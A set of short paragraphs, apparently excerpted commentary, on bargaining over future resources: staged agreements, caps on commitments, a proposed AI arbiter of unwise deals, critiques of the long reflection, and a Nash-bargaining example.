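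Parties may prefer a series of short agreements when they don't know how much is at stake. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent would turn out to be. However, Forethought warns that whoever is stronger when an agreement expires will demand better terms, and that both sides may race to be in that position. Bargaining in stages prevents this only if the old agreement remains in force when the new talks fail.

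The reason to wait is that people may misjudge what they are giving away. To limit the damage, Forethought proposes capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%. People could also agree to cancel a deal if a trusted future AI model concludes that it was unwise given what they knew when they made it. The model would have to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, because people who lose a bet regret it even when it was reasonable.

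Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of a related proposal called the long reflection, in which humanity would put off irreversible decisions until it had thought carefully about its values. They argue that the proposal sounds liberal but risks becoming illiberal in practice, because somebody would have to stop people from acting on their own conclusions in the meantime, possibly for a very long time.

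Temporary arrangements can also decide more than people intend. A temporary equal split of a single resource becomes permanent if it is the starting point for later talks. Even if Carla and Dan at first divide only 100 of the 1,000 units equally, then use Nash's solution for the whole amount with that agreement as the baseline, Dan ends up with 330 units instead of 163.
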